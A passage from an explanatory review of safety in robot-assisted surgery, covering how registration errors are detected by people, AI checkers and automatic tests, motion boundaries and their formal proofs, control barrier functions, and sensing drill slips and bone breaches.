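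Only information from the brain itself, such as a new scan or electrical recordings, can confirm whether the registration still matches the brain's position. Software may eventually help surgeons decide where they need that evidence. Cho and colleagues cite a display by Geshvadi and colleagues that shows how confidence in the registration varies across the surgical area during a simulated tumour removal. A single figure for the whole head can't show this variation, because the tumour may have moved even if the bone at the edge of the opening is exactly where the system places it.

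### Tracking without markers

Markerless tracking aims to follow the bone or the robot by its shape in camera images, without attached balls or tags. Patients would need no extra pins in their bones, and a passing hand would be less likely to block everything the cameras need to see. Knocked markers would also no longer cause errors.

Huber and colleagues have developed a version for robots under sterile drapes, which hide the features that cameras normally use. An AI model finds the robot's silhouette in images from a pair of ordinary colour cameras, and the software adjusts the position of a virtual robot until its silhouette matches. The team trained the model on 1.43 million images from operations on pigs and human cadavers. They ran a benchmark with an undraped robot, and people helped the software find the outline. After the robot had moved through 12 poses, the typical error at the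 tool was 0.90 mm, compared with 0.48 mm for conventional tracking with a marker in a known position. The comparison favoured the marker because the team used only poses in which it was visible.

This system locates the robot but not the bone. In the pig experiment, the team still measured breathing with stick-on tags, which were visible 96.6% of the time, and registered the spine by touching landmarks. Tracking bone without markers is harder because blood, soft tissue and instruments cover it and the surgeon changes its shape by cutting. A depth camera can match the visible surface to the scan, as the surgeon does by touch in surface matching, but it can make the same mistakes, such as matching the scan to the neighbouring vertebra or treating a layer of tissue as bone.

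Such a system also fails differently. Cho and colleagues point out that conventional tracking has clear failure modes. If the camera can't see the marker, tracking stops and the team knows. An AI model that has lost part of the outline may keep producing a believable position that is 3 mm out. It may also work less well under lights and drapes that differ from those in the hospitals where its developers collected their images. A hospital could test for this on a plastic bone before using the system on patients.

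A markerless system therefore needs to detect when too little is visible and stop the robot. It could compare the positions calculated from two cameras and stop if they differ by more than a set limit. However, both positions would contain the same error if they were calculated with the same model from the same poor view. A physical landmark check is still useful because the surgeon's sense of touch doesn't depend on the images. The pointer needs to be tracked by a separate method, because an error shared by the bone and pointer positions could cancel out and make a bad registration look good.

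## How well people spot a faulty registration

When software matches an X-ray taken during surgery to the patient's CT scan, the surgeon usually checks the result by eye. The screen shows the X-ray with an outline of the bone drawn where the software has placed it, and the surgeon accepts or rejects the match. Much of the research on how often people get this decision right comes from Sue Min Cho's group at Johns Hopkins University, which also wrote the 2026 mini-review on human-centred assurance.

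### Judging an overlay at a desk

In *Visualization in 2D/3D registration matters for assuring technology-assisted image-guided surgery* (2023), Cho, Grupp and colleagues asked 22 people to judge overlays on 12 X-ray images of the pelvis. The team simulated the registration errors, so it knew how far off each overlay was.

The participants used three displays. One showed only the outline of the bone. Another added circles around areas where the outline and the X-ray might not match. The third added arrows from the outline to nearby features of the X-ray that might fit it better.

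People did better than guessing with all three displays, but not by much. Accuracy was highest with the arrows (65.1%) when the team used the same cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable errors for every display, and with the circles (70.4%) when it set a separate cut-off for each. Which of the two did better also depended on the measure of performance, so neither is clearly the better aid.

A faulty registration is hard to spot partly because a single X-ray contains little information about depth. An outline can look right, even on careful inspection, when the software has placed the bone several millimetres too close to or too far from the X-ray source.

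Cho, Taylor and Unberath (2024), in *Misjudging the Machine*, studied where people look while they judge an overlay. They recruited 22 people with a background in medical imaging or image processing and recorded their eye movements as they assessed 12 X-rays with the same three displays. These numbers match those in the 2023 study, so the recordings may come from the same sessions. The eye tracker failed for 12 participants, often because they had changed position or wore glasses, which left ten.

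The team divided each image into square patches and gave each patch a weight *w*, which was larger where the X-ray differed more from the image calculated from the CT scan. If a person's eyes stopped *f* times on a patch, the person's score for the whole image was

Σ *w*ᵢ *f*ᵢ

People with higher scores judged the size of the registration error more accurately (*p* = 0.016), as did people who spent longer looking at mismatched patches (*p* = 0.022). How widely their gaze wandered over the image had no detectable effect on accuracy.

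This evidence is fairly weak. The team tested four measures of gaze, and neither result has a *p* value below 0.0125, the threshold under a strict correction for multiple testing. The weights also depend on the mismatch, so a high score could partly reflect a badly aligned image that was easier to judge.

The circles and arrows did draw people's eyes to the right places. According to the study's supplementary tables, both raised the weighted number of fixations by about 30% compared with the outline alone. Cho and colleagues suggest that gaze data could one day help predict whether a person's assessment is reliable. A system might, for example, ask a surgeon who missed the worst-fitting area to look again. But the eye tracker failed for more than half of the participants, even though they were sitting at a desk, so it is far from useful in an operating room.

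### The same task beside a live robot

People judging registrations at a desk know that a mistake won't harm a patient, so they may be less careful than a surgeon would be. *Feeling the Stakes* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a more realistic setting changes how people judge registrations.

The researchers recruited 21 volunteers from a local university. Everyone first practised on six cases in an office. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to either the office or a mock operating room. The mock operating room had a plastic model of the patient under a surgical drape and a working robot arm that carried a thin metal wire. Both groups judged six more X-rays, each with an overlay on a single vertebra. The task imitated preparation for vertebroplasty, in which a doctor injects cement into a damaged vertebra through a needle.

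Participants clicked a button to see the overlay, accepted or rejected it, and rated their confidence. When someone accepted a registration in the mock operating room, the arm moved as if to insert a needle. In the office, a message appeared on the screen instead.

Afterwards, the team asked participants whether they had been in a simulated operating room with an active robot. It excluded three people whose answers didn't match the group they were in, which left nine in each group.

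| Average result | Mock operating room | Office | *p* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Specificity | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Click count | 11.0 | 5.5 | 0.022 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.48 | 3.33 | 0.53 |
| Care taken over decisions, out of 5 | 4.56 | 4.00 | 0.012 |
| Perceived impact of decisions, out of 5 | 4.33 | 3.00 | 0.006 |
| Rise in workload score since practice | 16.6 | 7.6 | 0.030 |

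People beside the robot clicked about twice as often, felt their decisions mattered more and reported a larger rise in workload. They did not feel more responsible for the outcome, and they were not measurably more accurate. Cho and colleagues think the task's difficulty probably explains why accuracy did not measurably improve. That seems plausible, because showing and hiding the overlay more often can't reveal an error that hardly appears in the image.

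The study was also too small to rule out a difference in accuracy. Based on the published averages and spreads, the 95% range for the effect of the mock operating room runs from about 14 percentage points worse to 20 points better. The comparison is also less reliable because the study excluded people after random assignment, so the remaining groups may differ in ways that chance would otherwise have balanced.

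The robot always followed a preset path, whether the registration was good or bad, so participants didn't see a needle go into the wrong place after a bad decision. Seeing that might have changed how they judged the next case.

### What would happen in 1,000 registrations

A surgeon can't tell from an accuracy of 73% how many faulty registrations would be missed, because that also depends on how common they are. Sensitivity and specificity, the shares of positive and negative cases that people judge correctly, are more useful. Cho and colleagues don't state whether "positive" means a faulty registration or a correct one, so both readings are worth working out.

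Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 registrations are faulty and that people perform as they did beside the robot. If "positive" means faulty, they catch 35 of the faulty registrations (0.70 × 50), accept the other 15, and reject about 219 of the good ones (0.23 × 950). If "positive" means correct, they accept about 12 of the faulty registrations (0.23 × 50) and reject 285 of the good ones (0.30 × 950).

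| Out of 1,000 registrations | If "positive" means faulty | If "positive" means correct |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty and rejected | 35 | 38 |
| Faulty but accepted | 15 | 12 |
| Good but rejected | 219 | 285 |
| Good and accepted | 731 | 665 |

On either reading, the check usefully lowers the share of faulty registrations from 5% of all those made to about 2% of those accepted. But the team would also reject between 23% and 30% of good registrations, and each rejection could mean taking another X-ray or repeating the registration. With six or seven false alarms for every fault caught, the team might reasonably come to doubt its rejections and accept overlays that look slightly wrong.

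Accuracy can be particularly misleading when faults are rare. In this example, someone who accepted every registration would be 95% accurate but catch no faults. The study probably used a much more even mix of good and faulty overlays, because in both groups the accuracy is almost the same as the average of sensitivity and specificity, as it would be if about half the overlays were faulty. A surgeon who sees 19 good overlays for every bad one may come to expect good ones, and so miss more faults than the participants did.

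The estimates are also very uncertain because each participant judged only six cases. The 95% range for the sensitivity of 0.70 is about 0.45 to 0.95, so if "positive" means faulty, the number of faulty registrations accepted could be from about 2 to 28.

The calculation also treats all faults alike, although people would probably notice a vertebral outline that was 20 mm too far to one side more often than one that was 2 mm off. If most faults in a hospital are large, the visual check will work better than calculated. An outline matched to the neighbouring vertebra is an important exception, because it is a whole vertebra out of place but may still fit the bone beneath it well.

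### Whether surgeons would do better

Even experienced surgeons sometimes mistake one vertebra for another. *Rapid patient-specific neural networks for intraoperative X-ray to volume registration* cites surveys in which nearly half of spinal neurosurgeons reported having operated on the wrong vertebra at least once in their careers, and attributes this to vertebrae being hard to tell apart on X-rays. The error may still be rare in any one operation, since surgeons perform many over a career. But a surgeon needs to identify the vertebra separately, for example by counting up from the base of the spine, before judging how well the outline fits.

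The experiments on overlays give little direct evidence about surgeons. Participants in the gaze study had some background in imaging, while those in the mock operating room were university volunteers with an average age of about 24. In the published peer reviews of the mock operating room study, one reviewer wanted professional participants, and another remained unconvinced because of the small sample, the lack of experts and the narrow task. Cho and colleagues replied that there is no standard definition of expertise in checking the output of algorithms, but they agreed that later studies should include experts.

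Surgeons read X-rays all the time, but they rarely find out afterwards that an overlay they accepted was 2 mm off, so years of practice may not teach them to recognise small errors. Surgeons do have information that the participants lacked, such as knowledge of the patient and the feel of the bone, and they can ask for another X-ray from a different angle. Because the experiments tested a single decision on its own, they may underestimate how many faults surgeons catch during an operation. But the experiments also left out interruptions, noise and time pressure, which could make surgeons miss more.

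A better test would use practising surgeons and mix a few faulty registrations into a long series of good ones. It would also let the surgeons use their normal checks, such as touching a landmark, and would record which faults each check caught. This would show whether the overlay helps surgeons find faults they would otherwise miss.

### An AI checker with explanations

Software might help if people can't reliably judge an overlay. Radiotherapy staff face a similar problem because they have to match new scans to the treatment plan before aiming radiation at a tumour. According to *Proof‐of‐concept study of artificial intelligence‐assisted review of CBCT image guidance*, therapists review every match during treatment, doctors review them daily and physicists usually do further checks each week. The workload grows with the number of scans, and tired reviewers may miss errors. *Automated quality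 assurance of rigid brain CT/MR image registration*, a 2026 paper on another AI checker, notes that many clinics still judge registration mainly by eye.

*Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025) presents an AI model designed to judge matches between X-rays and CT scans, which the researchers describe as the first of its kind. They compared the AI alone, people alone, people who saw the AI's verdict, and people who saw the verdict with an explanation.

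The AI alone had the highest accuracy. If everyone judged the same images, the people working with the AI must have overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and they would have been right more often if they had accepted its every verdict.

In a hypothetical example, an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. If people correct 6 of its 20 errors but wrongly change 10 of its correct verdicts, they are right in only 76.

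But the researchers also report that people working with the AI had higher sensitivity, specificity and precision (the share of positive verdicts that are correct) than people or the AI alone. They conclude that collaboration can improve how registrations are checked.

These findings are hard to reconcile if they all describe the same team judging the same images. When a share *s* of the cases is positive, accuracy is

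*s* × sensitivity + (1 − *s*) × specificity

A team that beat the AI on both sensitivity and specificity would therefore have to beat it on accuracy too. One possibility is that the version with explanations improved one measure and the version without them improved the other. Another is that some of the gains were only over people working alone, not over the AI.

Accepting a faulty registration can injure a patient, whereas rejecting a good one usually adds a few minutes and perhaps another X-ray. A team that is less accurate overall than the AI could therefore still be safer if it accepted fewer faulty registrations. To judge that, a hospital would need to know how many faulty registrations the team and the AI each accepted.

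Participants reported significantly less workload with the AI than without it. The explanations made them feel they understood its verdicts better, but didn't significantly change their trust or workload. A surgeon can feel that a verdict makes sense and still not notice that it is wrong. An explanation helps a surgeon catch an error only if it looks different when the AI is wrong, for instance by highlighting a shadow from a metal instrument that the AI has mistaken for the edge of a bone.

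### Automatic checks that can refuse a match

Software can also check a registration without a person judging every image. In 2015 Varnavas and colleagues published a system that matched X-rays of the spine to CT scans and then tested its own results. They proposed two tests. One measured how similar the real and calculated X-rays were. The other registered several vertebrae separately and checked whether the results agreed. If the software has matched one vertebra correctly and another incorrectly, their calculated positions are unlikely to fit together as they do on the scan.

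The team developed and tested the system on 417 low-quality X-rays from 31 procedures. With the similarity test, it produced correct registrations in 95.73% of cases and gave no result in the other 4.27%, so it accepted no incorrect registrations. Cho and colleagues give a failure rate of more than 6% for this system, which may refer to the test based on agreement between vertebrae.

In their mini-review, Cho and colleagues take this failure rate as evidence that algorithms alone are inadequate for checking registration. That conclusion seems too strong if, in most of the failures, the system gave no result. When that happens, the team can take another X-ray or register by another method, which is much safer than using a wrong registration. On these figures, the system also did far better than the participants in the mock operating room, although the images and tasks were different.

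A stronger objection is that the system may not work elsewhere because, as Cho and colleagues note, it relies on restrictive assumptions that don't generalise. The absence of accepted errors is also weaker evidence than it would be if the 417 images were independent, because images from the same patient tend to succeed or fail together. If each of the 31 procedures counts as one independent test, zero failures would be compatible with errors in up to about 9% of procedures. That limit would be higher if the team had used some of those procedures to develop the system.

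A hospital considering a system that checks registrations should ask for two figures: the share of wrong registrations it accepts and the share of all registrations it refuses. A manufacturer can easily lower the first by making the system refuse more often. If the system refuses too many good registrations, staff will probably look for ways around it.

### Showing how uncertain a match is

An accept-or-reject verdict doesn't show how certain the match is or where it might be wrong. Software can estimate this by trying many slightly different positions for the bone and comparing how well each fits the X-ray. If the only positions that fit well are within a fraction of a millimetre of each other, the match is fairly certain. If positions 5 mm apart in depth fit almost equally well, the software can warn the surgeon that the depth is doubtful even though the outline looks perfect. Depth errors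 are the ones people are most likely to miss when judging a single X-ray.

Such a warning is useful only if the uncertainty rises when the real error does. This can't be assumed, since the quality figure displayed after point registration gives almost no information about the error at the surgical target in an individual patient. The 2026 review by Cho and colleagues describes an earlier study in which the group measured how uncertainty relates to actual accuracy, which they consider a possible basis for confidence indicators. The next step would be to test whether people who see such an indicator accept fewer faulty registrations.

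Estimated uncertainty can also be low when the registration is wrong. If the software has matched the scan to the neighbouring vertebra, every small movement away from that position may make the fit worse, so the match will look certain. The software would have to compare positions a whole vertebra apart to detect the error, but a surgeon can catch it more simply by counting the vertebrae.

A single percentage is quick to read, but a surgeon can't tell from it what to do next. A display of the likely error in millimetres at the planned screw or cut, along with its direction, would be more helpful. An uncertainty of 2 mm may be acceptable along the length of a screw but not towards the spinal canal. The map by Geshvadi and colleagues comes closer to this by showing how confidence varies across the surgical area.

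### Augmented reality displays

Augmented reality overlays a virtual model of the bone on the surgeon's view of the patient, through a headset or on a screen. The surgeon can then compare the model with the real anatomy from several angles, which a single X-ray doesn't allow. Cho and colleagues cite two encouraging results. Fotouhi and colleagues found in 2020 that adding reflected views to the display helped people align virtual and real objects more precisely. Kantak and colleagues reported in 2024 that a system without markers could improve accuracy in targeting landmarks on the skull.

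Both studies measured how accurately people aligned or targeted something, not how often they noticed a faulty registration. Someone who is good at moving a model into place may still fail to see that software has placed one 2 mm off.

Judging depth remains difficult in augmented reality. In *Manual Registration in AR-Assisted Surgical Navigation*, Tang, Thabit and colleagues (2025) tested two tools intended to reduce the high error rates of aligning a virtual model by hand. One provides six separate controls, so that correcting a rotation doesn't also shift the model. The other holds the model at virtual pins while the user turns it. Both tools make adjustment easier, but the user still has to notice when the model is misaligned.

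The headset can add its own error, because the system has to know the headset's position to draw the virtual model in the right place. If that position is wrong, a good registration can look bad. If the headset and robot use the same faulty tracking marker on the bone, the model will appear displaced from the real bone, and the surgeon may notice. Where skin or muscle covers the bone, the surgeon can't make this comparison, and the virtual vertebra still looks convincing.

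*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a 2026 white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, identifies registration accuracy as one of the most critical measures for augmented reality displays and notes that current regulations lack standard metrics for it. A hospital could run its own simple test by displaying virtual models with known errors, including shifts in depth, over a plastic spine and recording which errors its surgeons notice. The test should include a spine under a layer of artificial tissue, since that is closer to what surgeons see when they work through small cuts.

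## Limiting the robot's motion and detecting when it goes wrong

Once the surgeon accepts a registration, the robot uses it to calculate where the tool may go, and control software can keep the tool inside that region. But a drill can slip, bend or break through bone while the screen still shows it on its planned path, so some robots also need sensors that respond to the bone itself.

### How a motion boundary works

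The surgeon or the planning software marks the permitted region on the scan, and registration places it on the patient. While the tool moves, the software repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. It calculates where the tip of the tool is.
2. It finds the distance *d* from the tip to the nearest edge of the region.
3. It measures how hard the surgeon is pushing, and in which direction, and converts this into a velocity.
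4. If the tip is far from the edge, it leaves the velocity alone. Within a set distance *D* of the edge, it reduces the part of the velocity that points towards the edge.
5. It sends the result to the motors.

Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013), in *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, describe a boundary of this kind for an experimental robot for surgery at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot hold the tool together, and the arm moves only as fast as the software allows. In the slow zone near the edge, the software changes the surgeon's velocity *v* to

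*v* − (1 − *d*/*D*)(*v* · *n*) *n*

Here *n* is an arrow of length one that points from the boundary straight into the permitted region, and *v* · *n* is the speed along that arrow. Suppose the slow zone is 4 mm deep and the surgeon pushes the tool straight toward the boundary at 20 mm/s. The tool slows to 10 mm/s at 2 mm away, to 5 mm/s at 1 mm, and to zero at the boundary. The formula doesn't affect sideways movement, so the tool can still slide along the boundary.

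Other arms move freely until the tool crosses the edge, then push back like a spring. This virtual wall gives slightly when pushed. If its stiffness is 20 newtons per millimetre and the surgeon pushes with 20 newtons, the tool goes 1 mm too far. Larby, Kershaw and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Drill Alignment in Surgical Robotics*, also used springlike forces to build a virtual drill guide, which pulls the drill back towards its planned axis but leaves the surgeon to move it along that axis.

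The skull-base robot used flat walls, which suit a box-shaped working space better than the curved surface of a nerve or vessel. For curved anatomy, software can divide the scan into small cubes and store in each one the distance to the nearest point of a protected structure, with negative values inside the structure. The software can then look up *d* almost instantly. *Improving Surgical Situational Awareness with Signed Distance Field* (2023) describes a virtual-reality drilling system that uses these distances to display the nearest structure's name and distance, sound an alarm, and push back against the surgeon's hand. The displayed text changes colour when the structure is within 1 mm.

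Colours can show the surgeon where the boundary is before the tool reaches it. Wang, Ishida and colleagues (2025) explain in *Critical Anatomy-Preserving & Terrain-Augmenting Navigation (CAPTAiN)* that Mako's screen shows bone still to be removed in green, finished areas in white and over-cut areas in red, and that a warning sounds if an instrument moves too fast. Their own training system marks a yellow warning layer and a red forbidden layer, each about 1 mm thick, around the spinal canal. In 110 virtual operations, 11 trainees and students completed 88% of the planned bone removal with the colours and 74% without them. The virtual spine was always exactly where the software showed it, but a patient's spine may not be.

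### A boundary in the wrong place

Suppose the planned boundary should stop a saw 2 mm short of a ligament behind the knee, but a registration error has shifted the boundary 3 mm too far back. The blade can go 1 mm into the ligament before the arm resists. At the front of the knee, the arm may stop the surgeon from reaching bone that was planned for removal. In both places the robot is enforcing the boundary as programmed, and the screen shows the blade inside it throughout.

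A firm virtual wall may make a bad registration more convincing, because the surgeon feels resistance roughly where they expect it from the plan. Unexpected resistance over bone that plainly needs cutting is a reason to stop and check a landmark rather than push harder.

Designers can allow for the error by moving the boundary inwards. A 3 mm margin would have protected the ligament in this example, but left a 3 mm strip of bone for the surgeon to remove by hand. That may be acceptable at the base of the skull, but in a knee the implant has to sit flat on the cut surface, so the leftover strip would defeat much of the purpose of using a robot.

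### Proving that the tool will stay inside

Engineers usually test boundary software by pushing the tool towards the boundary many times and checking that it stops. These tests can find faults, but they can't cover every speed, direction and arrangement of boundary walls. A formal proof can cover all of these cases for a mathematical model of the robot.

*Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software* (Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides, 2013) explains the method. Engineers first write a model that combines the software's decisions with equations for the arm's motion. They then set out to prove that if the tool starts in a safe place, it remains in a safe place at every moment, whatever the surgeon does. To do this, they show that if the tool is safe at the start of one control cycle, it stays safe through to the start of the next, and therefore for as long as the robot runs. A computer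 program checks every step of the proof.

The skull-base robot needed such an analysis because its designers had changed how the boundary slowed the tool. An earlier version had kept the tool inside the permitted region during experiments, but near a wall it slowed movement in every direction, even away from the wall. The designers switched to the formula above, which slows only movement at right angles to the wall. They knew that the calculation behaved oddly where walls met at sharp angles, but didn't know whether this mattered in practice.

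Kouskoulas and colleagues first proved that a single wall was safe if the software responded instantly. But the real system could take up to 18.2 milliseconds to respond. A tool moving at 100 mm/s travels 1.8 mm in that time, so it could cross a slow zone 1 mm deep before the software reacted. The team redesigned the software to predict where the tool would be at the end of each cycle and slow it in advance. They could then prove that one wall was safe even with the delay.

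The proof failed when there were several walls, which revealed a real fault in the software. The software corrected the velocity for one wall and then for the next, and the second correction could push the tool back through the first wall. In a simplified example, two walls meet at 60° and the surgeon pushes the tool into the corner at 10 mm/s. The software removes all movement towards the first wall, so the tool slides along that wall and approaches the second at 7.5 mm/s. To stop this, the software adds 7.5 mm/s directly away from the second wall. Because the walls partly face each other, half of that added velocity is towards the first wall, and the tool passes through it at 3.75 mm/s.

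To fix this, the team went back to slowing the whole movement, by multiplying the velocity by a number between 0 and 1. This doesn't change the tool's direction, so slowing it for one wall can't send it towards another. If the tool is 1 mm from a wall and would travel 1.82 mm towards it in the next cycle, the software multiplies its velocity by 1/1.82, or about 0.55, so that it just reaches the wall. The new version slows the tool only when it is heading for a wall, so the surgeon can pull away freely.

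The final proof covers any number of flat walls at any angles. It has 156,024 steps, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check it. With the new design, the surgeon feels the tool slow gradually and stick at the wall. A design in the second 2013 article, proved safe for one wall, instead stops the tool abruptly and lets it slide along the wall. Because this stop comes without warning, the surgeon needs a display showing how close the wall is.

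The proof is only as good as its assumptions, several of which can fail in an operating room.

| What the proof assumes | How it could fail during surgery |
|---|---|
| The tool starts inside the permitted region | The surgeon registers again during a cut and the boundary moves past the blade |
| The software has the true position of the tip | The registration is wrong, a marker has moved or the drill has bent |
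| The software responds within 18.2 milliseconds | The computer is overloaded |
| The arm promptly moves at the commanded velocity | The arm flexes or a motor develops a fault |
| The surgeon's force changes at a steady rate within each cycle | Bone suddenly gives way and the hand jerks forward |
| Only the tip matters | The shaft or the side of a wide burr touches something outside the region |

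The proof also covers only the software's design, so the finished code could still contain a programmer's mistake. It applies only to regions enclosed by flat walls with no inward bulges, so it doesn't cover a space that curves around a nerve. *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots* (2020) presents boundaries that are made directly from surface models of the anatomy and can curve inward or outward. In a cutting test on plastic skulls, these boundaries improved path accuracy and depth control compared with ordinary remote control.

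A proof is still worth having, because a few test cuts could easily have missed the fault at sharp corners, which depended on an unusual combination of geometry and movement. If a manufacturer says that its boundary is mathematically guaranteed, a hospital should ask what assumptions the guarantee depends on and how the robot detects when one of them no longer holds.

### Control barrier functions

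A newer way to design boundaries uses a control barrier function, a formula *h* that is positive inside the permitted region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The software allows a movement only if

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α* *h*

where *α* is a positive number that the designer chooses. If *h* is simply the distance to the edge and *α* is 5 per second, the tool may approach at up to 50 mm/s from 10 mm away, but at only 5 mm/s from 1 mm away. The permitted speed shrinks along with the distance, so in theory the tool never crosses the edge. When a command would break the rule, the software makes the smallest change that satisfies it.

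The rule applies whether the command comes from a surgeon's hand, a fixed program or an AI model, so it is also useful for more autonomous robots. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) adds this type of barrier to a robot that learns to stitch soft tissue. The barrier keeps the tool inside an egg-shaped region so that the robot can't tear the tissue by pulling the needle too far. The system already tries to detect unfamiliar situations, and the barrier is a backup in case that detection fails. Cho and colleagues cite work by Xian and colleagues that uses barrier functions to protect the surgeon standing next to the arm.

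*Safety-Ensured Robotic Control Framework for Cutting Task Automation in Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2025) concerns a robot that cuts away diseased lining of the gut. It argues for barrier functions on the grounds that older virtual boundaries lack formal guarantees. That claim is too broad, since Kouskoulas and colleagues had proved one such boundary safe 12 years earlier. Barrier functions and virtual boundaries both calculate the distance to the edge from a measured position, so if that position is wrong, the guarantee applies to the wrong place.

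Ao, Prajapat and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-Sub-Gaussian Model Predictive Control for Safe Ultrasound-Image-Guided Robotic Spinal Surgery*, tried to make the safety guarantee account for measurement error. In their design, one robot arm holds an ultrasound probe over the spine and another holds the drill. An AI model outlines the bone in the ultrasound image, and software matches the outline to the CT scan to estimate where the drill is relative to the planned screw. The estimate can vary at random, or it can be off in the same direction every time, which averaging can't correct. Most earlier methods of this type allowed only for random error.

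The controller calculates a zone around the drill's estimated position that should contain its true position at least 99% of the time. It then plans several movements ahead, keeping the whole zone inside a funnel-shaped region that leads into the pedicle. After making the first movement, it takes a new measurement and plans again. When the measurements get worse, the zone grows, so the drill has to stay further from the region's edges.

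The team tested the controller only in simulation, with breathing and drilling forces recorded from pigs.

| Controller | No breach of the side wall | Breach under 2 mm | Drilled too deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ao and colleagues' design | 33.5% | 66.5% | 0% |
| Same design with slow ultrasound | 29.0% | 71.1% | 0% |
| Allows for random error only | 34.0% | 66.0% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary position control | 8.9% | 78.9% | 6.5% |

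The new design was clearly safer than ordinary position control, which left about 12% of results more than 2 mm outside the pedicle. But two-thirds of the new design's results were also slightly outside, because the team had set the limit 2 mm outside the bone wall instead of at the wall. The percentages aren't whole numbers even though there were 100 test runs, so they are probably shares of moments within the runs and can't be read as shares of patients.

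The bigger concern is that the error limits may not hold in a real operation. The team estimated them from 100 runs in the same simulator it used for the test. The simulated patient was rigid, and the AI model had learned from simulated ultrasound images. If a real patient's tissue caused the model to make errors larger than the limit, the 99% figure would no longer apply. That figure also refers to each moment of drilling, so the chance of staying safe for a whole operation could be lower. Another method in the comparison assumed the worst possible error at every step. It never broke through the bone, but its zone was so large that the drill never reached the target.

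### When the drill slips or bends

The drill tip can skid down sloping bone even when the robot holds its guide tube in the right place. Surgeons call this skiving. *Utility of a Navigated High-Speed Drill in Robotic-Assisted Screw Placement* lists the usual causes: uneven bone, a steep angle of entry, pressure from soft tissue, pushing too hard and a blunt drill bit.

The screen may not show that the drill has bent, because the software generally calculates the tip's position from that of the arm or the tool's handle, as if the drill were straight. If 50 mm of drill sticks out beyond the guide and is pushed 2° off line, the tip moves by about 1.7 mm but the displayed tip doesn't move.

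The direction of the slip depends on the cause. In *Assessing the Intraoperative Accuracy of Pedicle Screw Placement*, most of the wires placed with the Renaissance robot entered the bone too far towards the feet and too far out to the side, which is consistent with sliding down the slope of the facet joint. *Pedicle screw placement accuracy of bone-mounted miniature robot system* warns that tight soft tissue, such as muscle, can instead push the guide tube inwards, towards the spinal canal. It reports that this pressure is greatest in conventional operations through a midline cut and least when the surgeon works through small punctures in the skin.

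A slip can leave the angle of the screw almost unchanged, so a surgeon who checks only the angle can miss it. In *Pedicle screw accuracy assessment in ExcelsiusGPS® robotic spine surgery*, one of the eight robot-guided screws was angled almost as planned but lay more than 5 mm from its plan at both the head and the tip, probably because the drill had entered the bone in the wrong place. All eight screws were still in an acceptable position on the scan.

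Surgeons can prevent some slips by planning a flatter entry point. *Analysis of guide wire displacement in robot-assisted spinal pedicle screw implantation* found fewer displaced wires when surgeons entered at the base of a small bony ridge called the accessory process instead of on the ridge. The difference disappeared once the analysis adjusted for other factors, but only 18 entry points were on the ridge, too few to show whether the entry point matters. During drilling, the usual advice is to use a sharp bit at high speed with light pressure, and to let it cut a small notch before advancing it.

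In February 2026, Sellemi, Chaker and colleagues reported in *Primary Experimental feedback on a co-manipulated Robotic system for Assisted Cervical Surgery* how far a drill strays when surgeons push it along a path held by a robot. Eight experienced surgeons drilled into a 3D-printed model of the neck. The robot lined itself up with the planned path, and the surgeon adjusted the entry point by hand. The arm then allowed movement only along the drill's axis while the surgeon drilled 15 mm deep. The paper describes 16 drillings, 15 with usable data, although its summary mentions 14.

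The error was near zero while the drill was in the air and grew once it touched the model. In the example that the team shows in detail, the error reached 1.2 mm in one direction, while the angle stayed within 1° of the plan. But the median errors across all the drillings were about 0.2 mm or less in each direction and about half a degree in angle. The arm was a general-purpose collaborative robot, a type designed to give way when pushed, which makes it safer to work beside but less stiff under a drill.

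Sellemi and colleagues consider these errors clinically acceptable. That seems optimistic for the neck, where a screw may have less than 1 mm of room on each side. The team measured deviation from the point where each recording began, so the results would not include an error in the entry point. They also calculated the drill's position from the arm's own sensors, which can't detect bending of the bit. The printed plastic was more uniform than bone, and the study did not compare the robot with drilling by hand. It does show that a check made in the air can look perfect but be a poor guide to where the drill will go under load.

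### Sensing a breakthrough

Surgeons who drill by hand rely partly on touch and hearing. A pedicle has a hard shell and a spongy core, so resistance falls as the drill enters the core and rises again if it reaches the far wall. The pitch of the drill's sound changes too. Wang and colleagues note that these cues are weaker at the back of the spinal canal, where a soft ligament lies directly under part of the bone and the drill may pass into it without an obvious change.

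A robot can measure the same signals continuously.

| Signal | What changes near a breach | What can hide or imitate the change |
|---|---|---|
| Force | It rises at the hard wall and drops as the drill breaks through | Soft bone, breathing, the surgeon's own push |
| Vibration | The pattern changes with the density of the bone | A worn bit, a flexible arm |
| Sound | The pitch changes | Suction and other noise in the room |
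| Electrical conductivity | It rises as the tip nears fluid or soft tissue | Blood already in the hole, growth cartilage |

The rise in force at the bone's inner wall is the useful warning that the drill is about to break through. By the time the force drops, the tip is already through and the drill may lunge forward. If an arm flexes 1 mm for every 10 newtons and is pressing with 10 newtons, it springs forward about 1 mm when the resistance disappears.

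Breathing moves the bone toward and away from the drill, which changes the force even when the drill isn't cutting. In *Model-Based Compensation of Moving Tissue for State Recognition in Robotic-Assisted Pedicle Drilling*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2020) predicted the vertebra's movement from the volume of air in each breath and corrected for it. In tests on fresh pig bone mounted on a moving platform, the robot succeeded in 95% of drillings with the correction.

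Measuring electrical conductivity has given the most striking results. The French company SpineGuard makes a sensor, already in clinical use, that passes a small current between two electrodes at the tip of a drilling tool. Hard bone conducts poorly, spongy bone conducts better, and blood and soft tissue conduct best. When the tip starts to break through the wall of the spinal canal, fluid seeps in through tiny cracks, and the measured conductivity jumps before the tip is fully through.

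In *Ex vivo breach detection using electrical conductivity during robotic pedicle drilling* (October 2026), Perez Velasquez, Teyssere and colleagues put this sensor on a robot that drills by itself and stops when the signal rises. They used fresh pig vertebrae rather than human cadavers, and placed the vertebrae in salt water that conducts about as well as the fluid around the spinal cord.

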